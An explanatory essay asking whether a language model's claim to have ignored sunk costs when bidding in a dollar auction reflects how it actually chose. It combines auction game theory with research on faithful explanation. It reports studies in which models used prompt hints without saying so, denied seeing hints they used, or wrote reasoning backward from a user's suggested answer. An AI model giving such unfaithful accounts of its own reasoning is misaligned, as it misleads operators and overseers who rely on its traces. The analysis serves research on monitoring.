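# Does a language model's talk of avoiding sunk costs reflect how it chose its bids?

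## What a bidder claims when it says it ignored sunk costs

A sunk cost is money already spent or owed that no present choice can recover. In standard economic theory, only future costs and gains should count in a decision. People often let past spending count anyway, a mistake economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a rock concert. You have paid $50 for a ticket, and five minutes in, the sound is awful and the band is playing badly. Many people stay, although they would have left if the concert had been free.

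Developers are now building agents out of large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text) to bid, price and negotiate in online markets. Such an agent often comments on its bid, and the comment may include a sunk-cost statement, a sentence saying that it ignored the money already lost. Some people have little other evidence of how the agent chose its bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small models as auction bidders, points out that a company running another firm's bidding agent can read the agent's reasoning but cannot replace it.

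No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a model's statement about sunk costs describes how it chose its bid. Researchers have studied how models bid in auctions where nothing is sunk, how they choose after past spending in other kinds of decisions, and how accurate their explanations are in general. This research bears on the question only indirectly, and it helps only once we know what the statement claims. That is easier to see in an auction whose rules include a sunk cost.

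### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik, in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971), described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar bill, but the second-highest bidder must also pay what he bid and gets nothing. Suppose that A has bid 95 cents and B a dollar. If A stops now, he loses 95 cents. If he bids $1.05 and B gives up, he loses only five cents. B can then make the same calculation. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's advice to play the game at a party, when spirits are high, and his remark that combined payments of three to five dollars were not unusual.

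With just two people bidding, the trailing bid is a sunk cost in the full sense: its owner will pay at least that much whether he stops, wins or loses later. (In a larger crowd this is not quite so, since under Shubik's rule a bidder who drops to third place owes nothing.)

Let bids rise in steps of five cents. Your standing bid is $0.80, your rival's is $0.85, and you may raise to $0.90 or quit. Quitting yields −$0.80. Write p for the chance that the rival quits after your raise, and suppose that you will quit yourself if he does not. Then you win the dollar with probability p, and you pay $0.90 either way, so raising yields on average

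p × (1 − 0.90) + (1 − p) × (−0.90) = p − 0.90.

This beats −0.80 when p is greater than 0.10.

Now make every bid a dollar higher. You stand at $1.80, the rival at $1.85, and the next bid is $1.90, for a prize still worth only $1. Quitting yields −1.80, raising yields p − 1.90, and the threshold is 0.10 again. The extra dollar has dropped out because you lose it in either case. At any height of the bidding you are staking ten more cents on a chance of winning a dollar, and a bidder who ignores sunk costs has only to ask whether that chance is better than one in ten. (The freedom to raise again later can only improve the prospect of raising now. A p above 0.10 is therefore always enough, and a slightly lower one may do if the rival looks likely to give up soon.)

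*Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) looks for equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In one of them, two rivals keep outbidding each other, and whoever is behind quits with probability 2δ/v at every turn, where δ is the step between bids and v is the value of the prize. For five-cent steps and a one-dollar prize, this probability is again 0.10, whatever the current price. A bidder who faces such a rival expects to do equally well by quitting or raising, so he may as well raise nine times in ten himself, and the price can pass a dollar without either bidder committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation people observe may be a failure of coordination among rational bidders.

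That explanation probably does not cover everything Shubik saw. The auctioneer collects no more than a dollar on average in any of their equilibria, and if two players follow the equilibrium just described, their combined payments should exceed three dollars in only about one contest in twenty. Still, a high bid alone is poor evidence of a fallacy.

### Why ignoring sunk costs does not mean stopping

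In the dollar auction, a bidder who ignores sunk costs may still have reason to raise, although people usually invoke the sunk-cost fallacy to warn somebody who has gone on too long. Suppose that a model with a standing bid of $0.80 quits and explains that it did not want to fall for the fallacy. Ignoring sunk costs justifies quitting only if the rival's chance of giving up, p, is less than one in ten. If p were 0.30, a bidder who ignored sunk costs would raise, because quitting would cost 20 cents on average.

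Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, also shows, by a different method, that whether a bidder should stop depends on what its rival will do. He analysed a dollar auction with no upper limit, using a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof). He found that two players who both plan to stop at every turn are not in equilibrium, because a player who is sure that the other will stop does better to bid once more and take the prize. He says he had believed the opposite until his attempts to prove it with the software kept failing. The players are in equilibrium if one always continues and the other always stops, because stopping is the right choice against a rival who never will.

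Before its first bid, a model has no sunk costs to ignore. If it refuses to open the bidding because it expects a long and costly contest, it is basing that decision on future costs. Ødegaard and Zheng describe an equilibrium of this kind, in which one player bids five cents and everyone else stays out because each expects a second bid to start a bidding war with an average payoff of zero. If a model attributes such a refusal to avoiding sunk costs, the choice may be sensible but the explanation wrong.

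### A number for the bias

Let L, a number zero or greater, measure how strongly past losses affect a bidder, so that quitting feels worse than it is by L times the amount already committed. With a standing bid of s dollars, quitting now feels like −s − Ls, and the bidder raises when p exceeds 0.10 − Ls. If L is 0.05, for illustration, the threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.06 at a standing bid of $0.80 and to 0.01 at $1.80. Above $2.00, the bidder would raise even with no hope that the rival will quit.

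Kleinberg and colleagues use a parameter of the same form, which they write λ, and their example of a slot machine brings out a further distinction. The machine pays $10 with probability one third. The casino charges $3 for the first round, which is a good bet, and $4 for the second, which is not. Consider a player with λ = 1/3 who has lost the first round. Quitting feels to him like losing a dollar (a third of the three he spent), while the second round loses him only 67 cents on average, so he plays. Kleinberg and colleagues call him naive if he did not see this coming. A sophisticated player with the same bias foresees that he would play the second round after a loss, works out that the whole outing is worth about −11 cents, and never sits down. Here, for once, a worry about sunk costs does belong in the decision to enter, though what it expresses is distrust of one's later self. (The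 thresholds for L above are those of a naive bidder.)

The bias also often has no effect on what a bidder does. At a standing bid of $0.80, a bidder with L = 0.05 acts differently from an unbiased one only if p is between 0.06 and 0.10. Both would raise against a rival who quits half the time and stop against one who never quits. We can therefore learn very little about L from a single sensible bid.

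We would have to measure how large L is in people and whether language models have anything like it, and results for people are an uncertain guide to models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with published laboratory results. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, whereas most of the models that did not make the best bid went too low. Those auctions involved no sunk costs, but since the human error was reversed there, researchers should not assume that models share human errors in other settings.

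### When past spending may rightly matter

A bid can depend on money already lost without any fallacy, most plainly when bidders have a budget. Suppose you and your rival each have exactly $1.00 to spend, you both know it, and you stand at $0.80 against $0.85. A bidder at $0.90 facing $0.95 will bid $1.00 and win. A bidder at $0.85 facing $0.90 will therefore quit, because raising to $0.95 would only provoke that last bid. So you should raise to $0.90, and your rival will quit. If you each had $1.05 instead, every step would move up by five cents, so your rival would answer a bid of $0.90 and you should quit. If you both started with $1.05 and each lost five cents in an earlier auction, that loss is therefore a good reason to raise instead of quitting.

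According to Ødegaard and Zheng, several earlier game theorists gave all bidders a common budget so that this kind of backward reasoning would rule out escalation. Lescanne (2018) takes the opposite case in *Bubbles are rational*, arguing that unlimited escalation is rational for bidders who believe that resources will never run out. Neither assumption is safe for a model whose prompt doesn't mention its funds.

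Past bids also carry information about the rival. Suppose you think he is equally likely to be someone who quits three times in ten or someone who never quits. At first p is 0.15, and raising pays. After he has answered one of your raises, p is about 0.12, and after two it is just under 0.10, because each answer makes it more likely that he never quits. Raising no longer pays, so you should stop. The raises he answered added to your losses and also gave you evidence about him, but only the evidence is a reason to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a similar case, which they credit to McAfee and colleagues (2010), in which nobody knows how long a project will take and the time already spent can be evidence of how much time remains.

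A test for the sunk cost fallacy has to hold these things fixed. Raising every bid in a prompt by a dollar does not by itself hold them fixed, because a model may reasonably treat a rival who has bid $1.85 as more determined than one who has bid $0.85.

### What the model writes, and when

A prompt is the text a model receives, which here includes the rules and the standing bids. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave each model bidder a prompt with its opponents' names, the auction rules and the item's value to that bidder, and asked it to write a plan of at most fifty words before bidding. The models tended to exceed the limit, with a median of 68 words. Such a plan is a reasoning trace, which is text a model writes before its answer and can draw on when it answers. Some recent models write traces many pages long.

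A sunk-cost statement in a trace could in principle have affected the bid, since the model computes each new piece of text from all the text before it. An explanation written after the bid comes too late to affect it and can at best describe something that did, either inside the model or in a trace.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and takes it for the program's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

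Sunk-cost statements almost always sound plausible because they repeat textbook advice, are short, and fit a decision to quit as well as a decision to raise. A reader who finds one convincing has learned only that it sounds like good reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with its help but learn nothing about how it decides. Similarly, if sunk-cost statements happened to accompany the better bids, an operator might do well to trust those bids and still be mistaken about how the model chose them.

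Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the process it describes leaves something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, observes that nobody can inspect the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and may give different results for the same explanation.

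### Two claims in one sentence

A bidder that says "I ignored sunk costs" could be making either of two claims. The weaker one, the independence claim, is that past losses made no difference to the bid. The bidder would have bid the same if it had already lost more or less money, as long as its future prospects were unchanged. The stronger one, the causal claim, is that the bidder considered the losses and deliberately set them aside, so the thought "ignore sunk costs" helped to produce the bid.

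Neither claim implies the other. In the table the rival quits with probability 0.04, so an unbiased bidder should quit at any price.

| | The thought helped to produce the bid | The thought had no part in the bid |
|---|---|---|
| **The bid does not depend on past losses** | Left to itself the model has L = 0.05 and would raise at $1.80. The thought brings L to zero, and the model quits at $1.80 as it would at $0.80. | The model compares 0.04 with 0.10 and quits at either price. Past losses never enter the comparison. It adds the sentence because such sentences are common in talk about auctions. |
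| **The bid depends on past losses** | The thought lowers L from 0.10 to 0.05. At $0.80 the model now quits where it would have raised, but at $1.80 it would still raise. | L is 0.05 throughout. The model raises at $1.80, would have quit at $0.80, and writes the sentence all the same. |

The bottom row holds the errors people usually have in mind when they doubt a sunk-cost statement. On the left, the advice has too weak an effect. It could also have too strong an effect, in a model that quits more readily the more it has lost. On the right, the statement is false.

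The top right cell, which is easier to miss, includes a one-line program that compares p with 0.10. The program satisfies the independence claim but has no step that considers sunk costs. If it printed "I ignored sunk costs" after each bid, the statement would be true on the weaker reading. It would not be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it would describe a step that was never part of the decision. A language model may similarly have learned a sound bidding habit from one part of its training and a stock phrase about sunk costs from another.

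Zhu and colleagues found something close to this in auctions without sunk costs. They ran second-price auctions, where the best policy is to bid what the item is worth to you. When they added a short explanation to the rules that your bid decides whether you win but not what you pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans written under that prompt repeated the point. When they told models to think about the worst case for each bid, the share of plans with worst-case language rose from 2 to 43 per cent, but the bids did not detectably change. In a version with a rising price, where the right rule is to stay in while the price is below your value, models timed their exits equally well whether or not they had stated the rule.

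Zhu and colleagues ran the main experiments on four old models, chosen because they still made enough mistakes to study, and measured what a plan said by counting key phrases. None of this shows what went on inside the models. When a plan named an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly. But a plan can determine the bid even if one of its sentences has no effect, and a sunk-cost statement could well be such a sentence.

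The difference affects what an operator can expect from later bids. If the thought about sunk costs keeps past losses out of the bid, a trace without that thought is a warning, and instructing the model to think that way may help in a new kind of auction. If the bid comes from a habit that happens to leave losses out, the model may keep writing the same sentence in a setting where the habit fails and losses affect the bid. Varying the amount lost, with the rival's chance of quitting stated in the prompt, can test whether the bid is independent of past losses, but it gives the same result for both cells of the top row. Telling those apart requires changing the thought itself and checking whether the bid changes.

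## The view that the statement is a justification added to the choice

One view is that most sunk-cost statements belong in the right-hand column of the table above, where the thought had no part in the bid. On this view, the model chooses its bid by a process it does not describe and adds the statement because such statements make a bid look sensible. Even when the statement comes before the bid, it is a justification if the model would have bid the same without it.

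This view challenges the causal claim but does not settle the independence claim. Psychologists made much the same criticism of people's explanations decades before language models existed.

### Reasons that people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. People chose a pair more often the further to the right it lay. The shares from left to right were 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, which also mentions a 2006 replication with mixed results. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

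While the shoppers denied a real influence, other people Nisbett and Wilson studied reported one that was not real. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect.

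A sunk-cost statement can be wrong in either way. A bidder makes the shoppers' mistake if it says it ignored its losses when they affected its bid, because its independence claim is then false. It can also make the students' mistake by crediting its bid to a thought that had no effect on it, which makes its causal claim false.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it and answering from general knowledge, rather than by remembering how they chose. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job application that varied in five details, such as whether the applicant was good-looking or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how much such details would matter.

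For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated almost perfectly with the real effects (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the women's reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders were about equally wrong. The women were right where common knowledge was right, and having made the judgements themselves gave them no advantage. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

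Sunk-cost statements do badly by that standard. Anyone who has read an introduction to economics would guess that a sensible bidder ignores its losses, so even when a model's statement is true, an outsider could have supplied the same information.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. People who are interrupted while choosing, or trained to observe themselves, might also do better than people who answer a few seconds later.

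We also cannot tell from the stocking study whether position swayed any particular shopper, because some shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, they handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

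People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at once, and at most 26 per cent when later reports of noticing something are included. The rest explained a choice they had not made, with as much confidence and detail as they explained their real choices. Some gave reasons that could not have led to their original choice, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Others praised a smile while holding a portrait of a solemn woman, so their reason must have come from the original choice. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this method, which they call choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

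The mixture of reasons makes a simple verdict difficult. The same people, doing the same task and speaking in the same tone, gave some reasons that were certainly invented and some that were certainly real. A listener who had not seen the swap could not have told them apart.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Experimenters can test a model roughly as the shop tested its customers, by putting something in the prompt that sways the answer and then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even where it was wrong, and accuracy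 fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers that never mentioned the pattern.

Those models are long out of date. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, tested models trained to write long reasoning traces. The researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". If a model answers C with the hint but would have answered differently without it, the hint affected the answer, and a complete trace should mention it. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about 39 per cent.

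In a repetition, *Lie to Me* (2026), the figure was much higher: DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints that had influenced it 74.8 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* suggests three reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the company may have updated the model in the meantime, and its definition of an acknowledgement was broader. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which the figure was 59 per cent for the same model and 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the special training in reasoning. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was only 5.1 per cent in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), where the researchers planted extreme hints in the trace itself.

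With a range that wide, a single model has no fixed rate of disclosing what influenced it. The rate depends on what the influence is, how openly it appears in the prompt and what the experimenter accepts as a mention. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may disclose more or less. The experiments consistently support a weaker finding, that a model can use something in its prompt and leave it out of its explanation. Even in *Lie to Me*, this happened in about one in four of the answers that a hint had influenced.

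Past losses could affect a model's bid the way a hint affects its answer. The losses are in the prompt and may influence the bid, but a model that has learned what good reasoning sounds like would probably not cite them as its reason.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the steps in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and mapped which parts influence which. They could test a map by suppressing or swapping the corresponding parts in the original model.

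When the model added 36 and 59, they found two paths running side by side:

- One path works out the rough size of the answer. It registers that one number is near 36 and the other near 60, looks up roughly what two such numbers make, and arrives at "near 92".
- The other path works out the last digit. It registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, looks up that pair, and arrives at "ends in 5".

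The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The reply is partly right. The path for the last digit does use a memorised sum of 6 and 9, much as a schoolchild does. But no part of the map shows the model carrying a 1, and the 9 in 95 comes from the rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to do sums through a separate process that adjusted its internal workings, so its explanations need not match its calculations.

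Some evidence supports the map's description of the path for the last digit. The part that responds to a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model fills in the year of an article from volume 36 of a journal, because the journal's founding date makes the year end in 5. When the researchers replaced that part with the one for two 9s, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they report the successes. The addition example shows that a model *can* give a textbook account of a process that works differently, but not how often models do so. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models also seem to add in a way that schools don't teach, by manipulating numbers represented along a kind of spiral.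 They did not study how the models explain their addition.

This sum is the closest parallel in the evidence to a sunk-cost statement. Carrying the 1 is the textbook method for addition, just as ignoring sunk costs is the textbook advice for decisions that follow a loss. Warnings against sunk costs are common in economics writing, so a model trained on it can produce the phrase however it chose its bid. This last point is an inference, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a sum, and a model may choose a bid differently.

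Suppose a model has a crude habit in the dollar auction of quitting once the next bid would exceed the value of the prize. Its rival gives up three times in ten. At a standing bid of $0.80, the model correctly raises. At $1.80, it quits and says it did not want to fall for the sunk-cost fallacy. A reader who knew the textbook phrase but not the arithmetic would probably approve. However, a bidder who ignored sunk costs would raise at $1.80 as well. The model's bid does depend on how much it has already lost, but in the opposite direction to the usual fallacy.

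One weakness in the parallel is that the model gave its sum in a single word, with no written working, and explained it afterwards. A bidder that writes a trace first might do its reasoning in the text, just as a model that wrote out its addition could actually carry the 1.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can be a justification for an answer it already had. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by five, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. They saw no sign that the model calculated the cosine. Instead, it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by five to reach 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written working to reach the new one. On an easier problem, which needed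 the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 for the root whatever answer the user had suggested.

In a dollar auction, p, the chance that the rival quits, is hard to estimate. A model that has already decided to quit can write that p is about 0.05, and one that has decided to raise can write that it is about 0.20. With the threshold at 0.10, either estimate makes the choice look as if it ignored sunk costs, and the reader usually can't check the estimate. This is also an inference from arithmetic to auctions, but it suggests that a long trace with numbers deserves no more trust than a single sentence, at least when the model had to guess the number that determines the choice.

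### The general argument

Barez and colleagues draw on many such results to argue that a chain of thought (the usual name for a reasoning trace) should not be read as an account of how a model reached its answer. They found this reading in 244 of 1,000 recent papers on the technique. They consider a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps matter to the answer, and it discloses every relevant factor that affected the answer. They suggest testing the second condition by replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

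A sunk-cost statement could fail any of these. "I ignored sunk costs, so I quit" is unsound when p is 0.30. The statement is irrelevant if the model would have made the same bid after writing "I must win back what I have lost". It is incomplete if the model also quit because it was short of money but did not say so.

Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect failures. A language model works on many things at once, while a trace is one sentence after another, so when several routes lead to an answer, the text is likely to describe only one. Some of those routes can be redundant. A model that writes "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144 still answers 12 when an experimenter deletes that step, because it can reach the answer another way. Similarly, if deleting the sunk-cost statement leaves the bid unchanged, the thought may have had no effect, or it may have been one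 of two causes that were each enough to produce the bid.

They also mention that models sometimes make a mistake in a trace and later use the correct value without acknowledging the error. For example, a trace might give the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later use the correct figure, 13. Some calculation outside the text must have supplied the 13.

The argument from many parts working at once shows that a trace leaves a great deal out, as any short explanation must, but not that the trace is false. "Ice cream sales fell because it rained" summarizes thousands of separate decisions, and it can still be true. To show that a sunk-cost statement is false, one would have to show that past losses influenced the bid, or that the thought of ignoring them did not. Barez and colleagues note that the evidence about models' internal workings comes mostly from smaller models. They advise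 against relying on a trace without some further check, but they do not object to people using traces to communicate.

### Leaving something out and saying something false

The main reply to this view concerns the hint experiments. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint is incomplete, and that researchers have been wrong to call it unfaithful for that reason alone. On multi-step questions, they found that many of the traces that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means, since Barez and colleagues require completeness for faithfulness but also accept that an incomplete trace can be informative.

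The hint experiments mostly count cases in which a model doesn't mention something that influenced its answer. A model that writes "I ignored sunk costs" mentions a possible influence on its bid and denies that it had any effect. If its losses did sway the bid, the model has said something false rather than left something out.

Models do sometimes make false denials. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one. The cosine of 0.8 was also a false assertion, made in the middle of a trace. These cases don't show how common such errors are. A model might constantly leave out things that influenced it but seldom deny them, as many people do. It might equally write a stock phrase about sunk costs after every loss because the phrase is so easy to produce.

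How often a model admits that its losses swayed it is a poor guide to how often its claims to have ignored sunk costs are false. In a made-up example, a model that has already lost money makes 100 bids, and the losses sway 20 of them. If it admits this about 39 per cent of the time, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 admitted using Anthropic's hints, it does so for about 8 of the 20 bids. For the other 12, it may say nothing, or it may claim each time to have ignored sunk costs. If it also makes that claim, truthfully, about 40 of the 80 bids that the losses did not sway, the share of its claims that are false could be anywhere from zero to 23 per cent (12 of 52).

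The share of independence claims that are false also depends on how often past losses sway the model's bids. If they never do, every such claim is true, even if the model is bad at disclosing hints. In the strongest form of this view, the model writes the sentence equally often whatever set the bid, so the claim is false exactly as often as past losses sway its bids. A reader would then learn nothing from the statement about whether a loss swayed the bid, and would need to know how models behave after a loss.

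## The view that reasoning written before the bid helps to produce it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can draw on everything before it. According to a second view of sunk-cost statements, a model often works towards its bid in the trace, and the thought "ignore sunk costs" can be one of the steps, as the causal claim requires.

Suppose a model has bid $1.80 in the dollar auction and its rival has bid $1.85. If the model writes "I lose the $1.80 whatever I do, so I am staking ten cents on a chance of a dollar", it will probably go on to estimate that chance and compare it with one in ten. If it instead writes "I would be paying $1.90 for a dollar", it will probably quit. Whichever sentence it writes affects which calculation it does next. The model can also write down a result, such as that the rival's chance of quitting is about 0.12,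 and use it later without working it out again.

The same thought has less influence on the bid when it comes at the end of a trace. If the model has already compared 0.12 with 0.10 and written that it will raise, a closing remark about sunk costs can hardly change the bid, even though it comes first. So to judge whether a sunk-cost statement helped produce the bid, we need to know both that it came before the bid and how much the model had already decided when it wrote it.

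An explanation written after a bid cannot affect that bid, but it can affect the next one if the system keeps it in the model's input. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), bidders wrote a plan, bid, learned the result and wrote a reflection in each of 15 rounds, and each reflection stayed in their input for the later rounds. A model that writes "I was right to ignore my losses" after one bid may be more likely to ignore them in the next, even if the sentence was false.

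### Bids that need written steps

A typical language model runs through the same fixed sequence of operations for each token, however hard the problem is. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous result may not fit into that sequence. The model can then finish the calculation only by writing down intermediate results and using them as input for later steps. The trace for such a problem cannot be just a justification, because the model could not have reached its answer without it.

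A model hardly needs a reasoning trace to compare a chance of 0.04 with a threshold of 0.10, but it may need one to estimate that chance. In the earlier example with two kinds of rival, a bidder has to revise the odds between the two kinds each time the rival answers a raise, and then work out a new average. A model that had to name its bid at once might well get this wrong.

If a model has to write in order to use a piece of information, its writing should show that it is using that information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a test of this idea in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It gave models clues to questions that they could not otherwise have answered. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it.

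This helps explain why models often fail to mention the hints in the experiments described earlier. Following a hint such as "the answer is C" takes no work, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. Zaman and Srivastava object that those experiments rest on the assumption that a model can turn its internal computation into a clean step-by-step narrative. METR's monitor needed much less, because it only had to find signs of the clue in the text, and a model can leave those without admitting that it used the clue.

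Past losses, however, are more like the easy hint. The $1.80 already committed could influence a model's bid without any calculation, and so without leaving a sign in its trace. METR's result therefore supports trusting difficult reasoning in a trace, such as revising p, much more than it supports trusting a remark that past losses were ignored.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

Experimenters can find out whether a model depends on its trace by changing the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences each. The researchers then cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. If the model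 gives the same answer after two sentences as after four, the last two had no effect on the answer.

In a second test, the researchers used another model to put a mistake into one sentence and let the first model continue from there. One question said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2 per cent. When they changed 24 to 20 in its trace, it then calculated 6 per cent. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 per cent.

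The results varied widely between sets of questions. In the table, the effect of cutting and the effect of mistakes range from 0, where the change never altered the answer, to 1, where it always did. Each figure is an average over the places where the researchers made the change.

| Questions | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
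| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service examination | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Examination questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science questions | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the full trace changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On the easy science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so most of those traces explained answers the model would have given anyway. On the logic questions, the traces often changed the answer, but the model was right about as often as it was without them. Reasoning about sunk costs could likewise change a bid without improving it.

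Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the trace helped simply because a longer text gives the model more processing before it answers. When they replaced the trace with rows of dots, the model did no better than without a trace. To check whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information, they had a model reword the traces, and the answers were about as accurate as before. For the model they tested, the benefit seems to have come from what the traces meant.

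On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their traces than smaller ones did. Models also depended on them less for easy sums than for hard ones. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on a trace when it cannot do the task without one, which would explain both results. If so, replacing a bidding model with a more capable one may improve the bids but, on the same auctions, make the traces contribute less to them. A capable model given p in its prompt could probably choose correctly in the dollar auction without writing a trace.

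The model in the main experiments dates from 2023, and its traces were only a few sentences long. Lanham and colleagues also warn against reading too much into this kind of test. A trace that changes the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it, and the model may also write an accurate trace after settling on an answer.

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is partly determined by how the operator asks the question. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models depended more on their written reasoning when they first broke a question into smaller ones. Cutting or corrupting that reasoning changed the final answer much more often than it did with an ordinary reasoning trace. An operator could do something similar by asking a bidder for the rival's chance of quitting, then for the threshold, and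 then for a bid. The bid would probably depend more on those two figures, but not necessarily more on a remark about sunk costs that the model wrote next to them.

Inserting a mistake also has a weakness as a test, because the model may just copy the mistake into its answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that removing the last part of a trace had less effect than putting a wrong value into it, especially in small models that had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1. The models may have completed the shortened reasoning internally, but they often copied a wrong final value. In an auction, changing a last line such as "so I bid $0.90" would probably change the bid without showing whether a sunk-cost statement three lines above it had any effect.

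The smaller models in that study relied more on the end of the trace, while the larger ones were more sensitive to earlier steps. A larger model may therefore depend less on the line containing its answer but still use the line that sets up the problem. If so, a sunk-cost thought at the start of a trace could influence its bid, although the study did not look at bids.

### What small models lost between the trace and the bid

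Khaleti and colleagues, in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, looked at the link between trace and bid in auctions. They gave six freely available models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the value of an item and a menu of five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The winner would pay its own bid, so the best choice was the one with the largest expected profit:

chance of winning × (value − bid).

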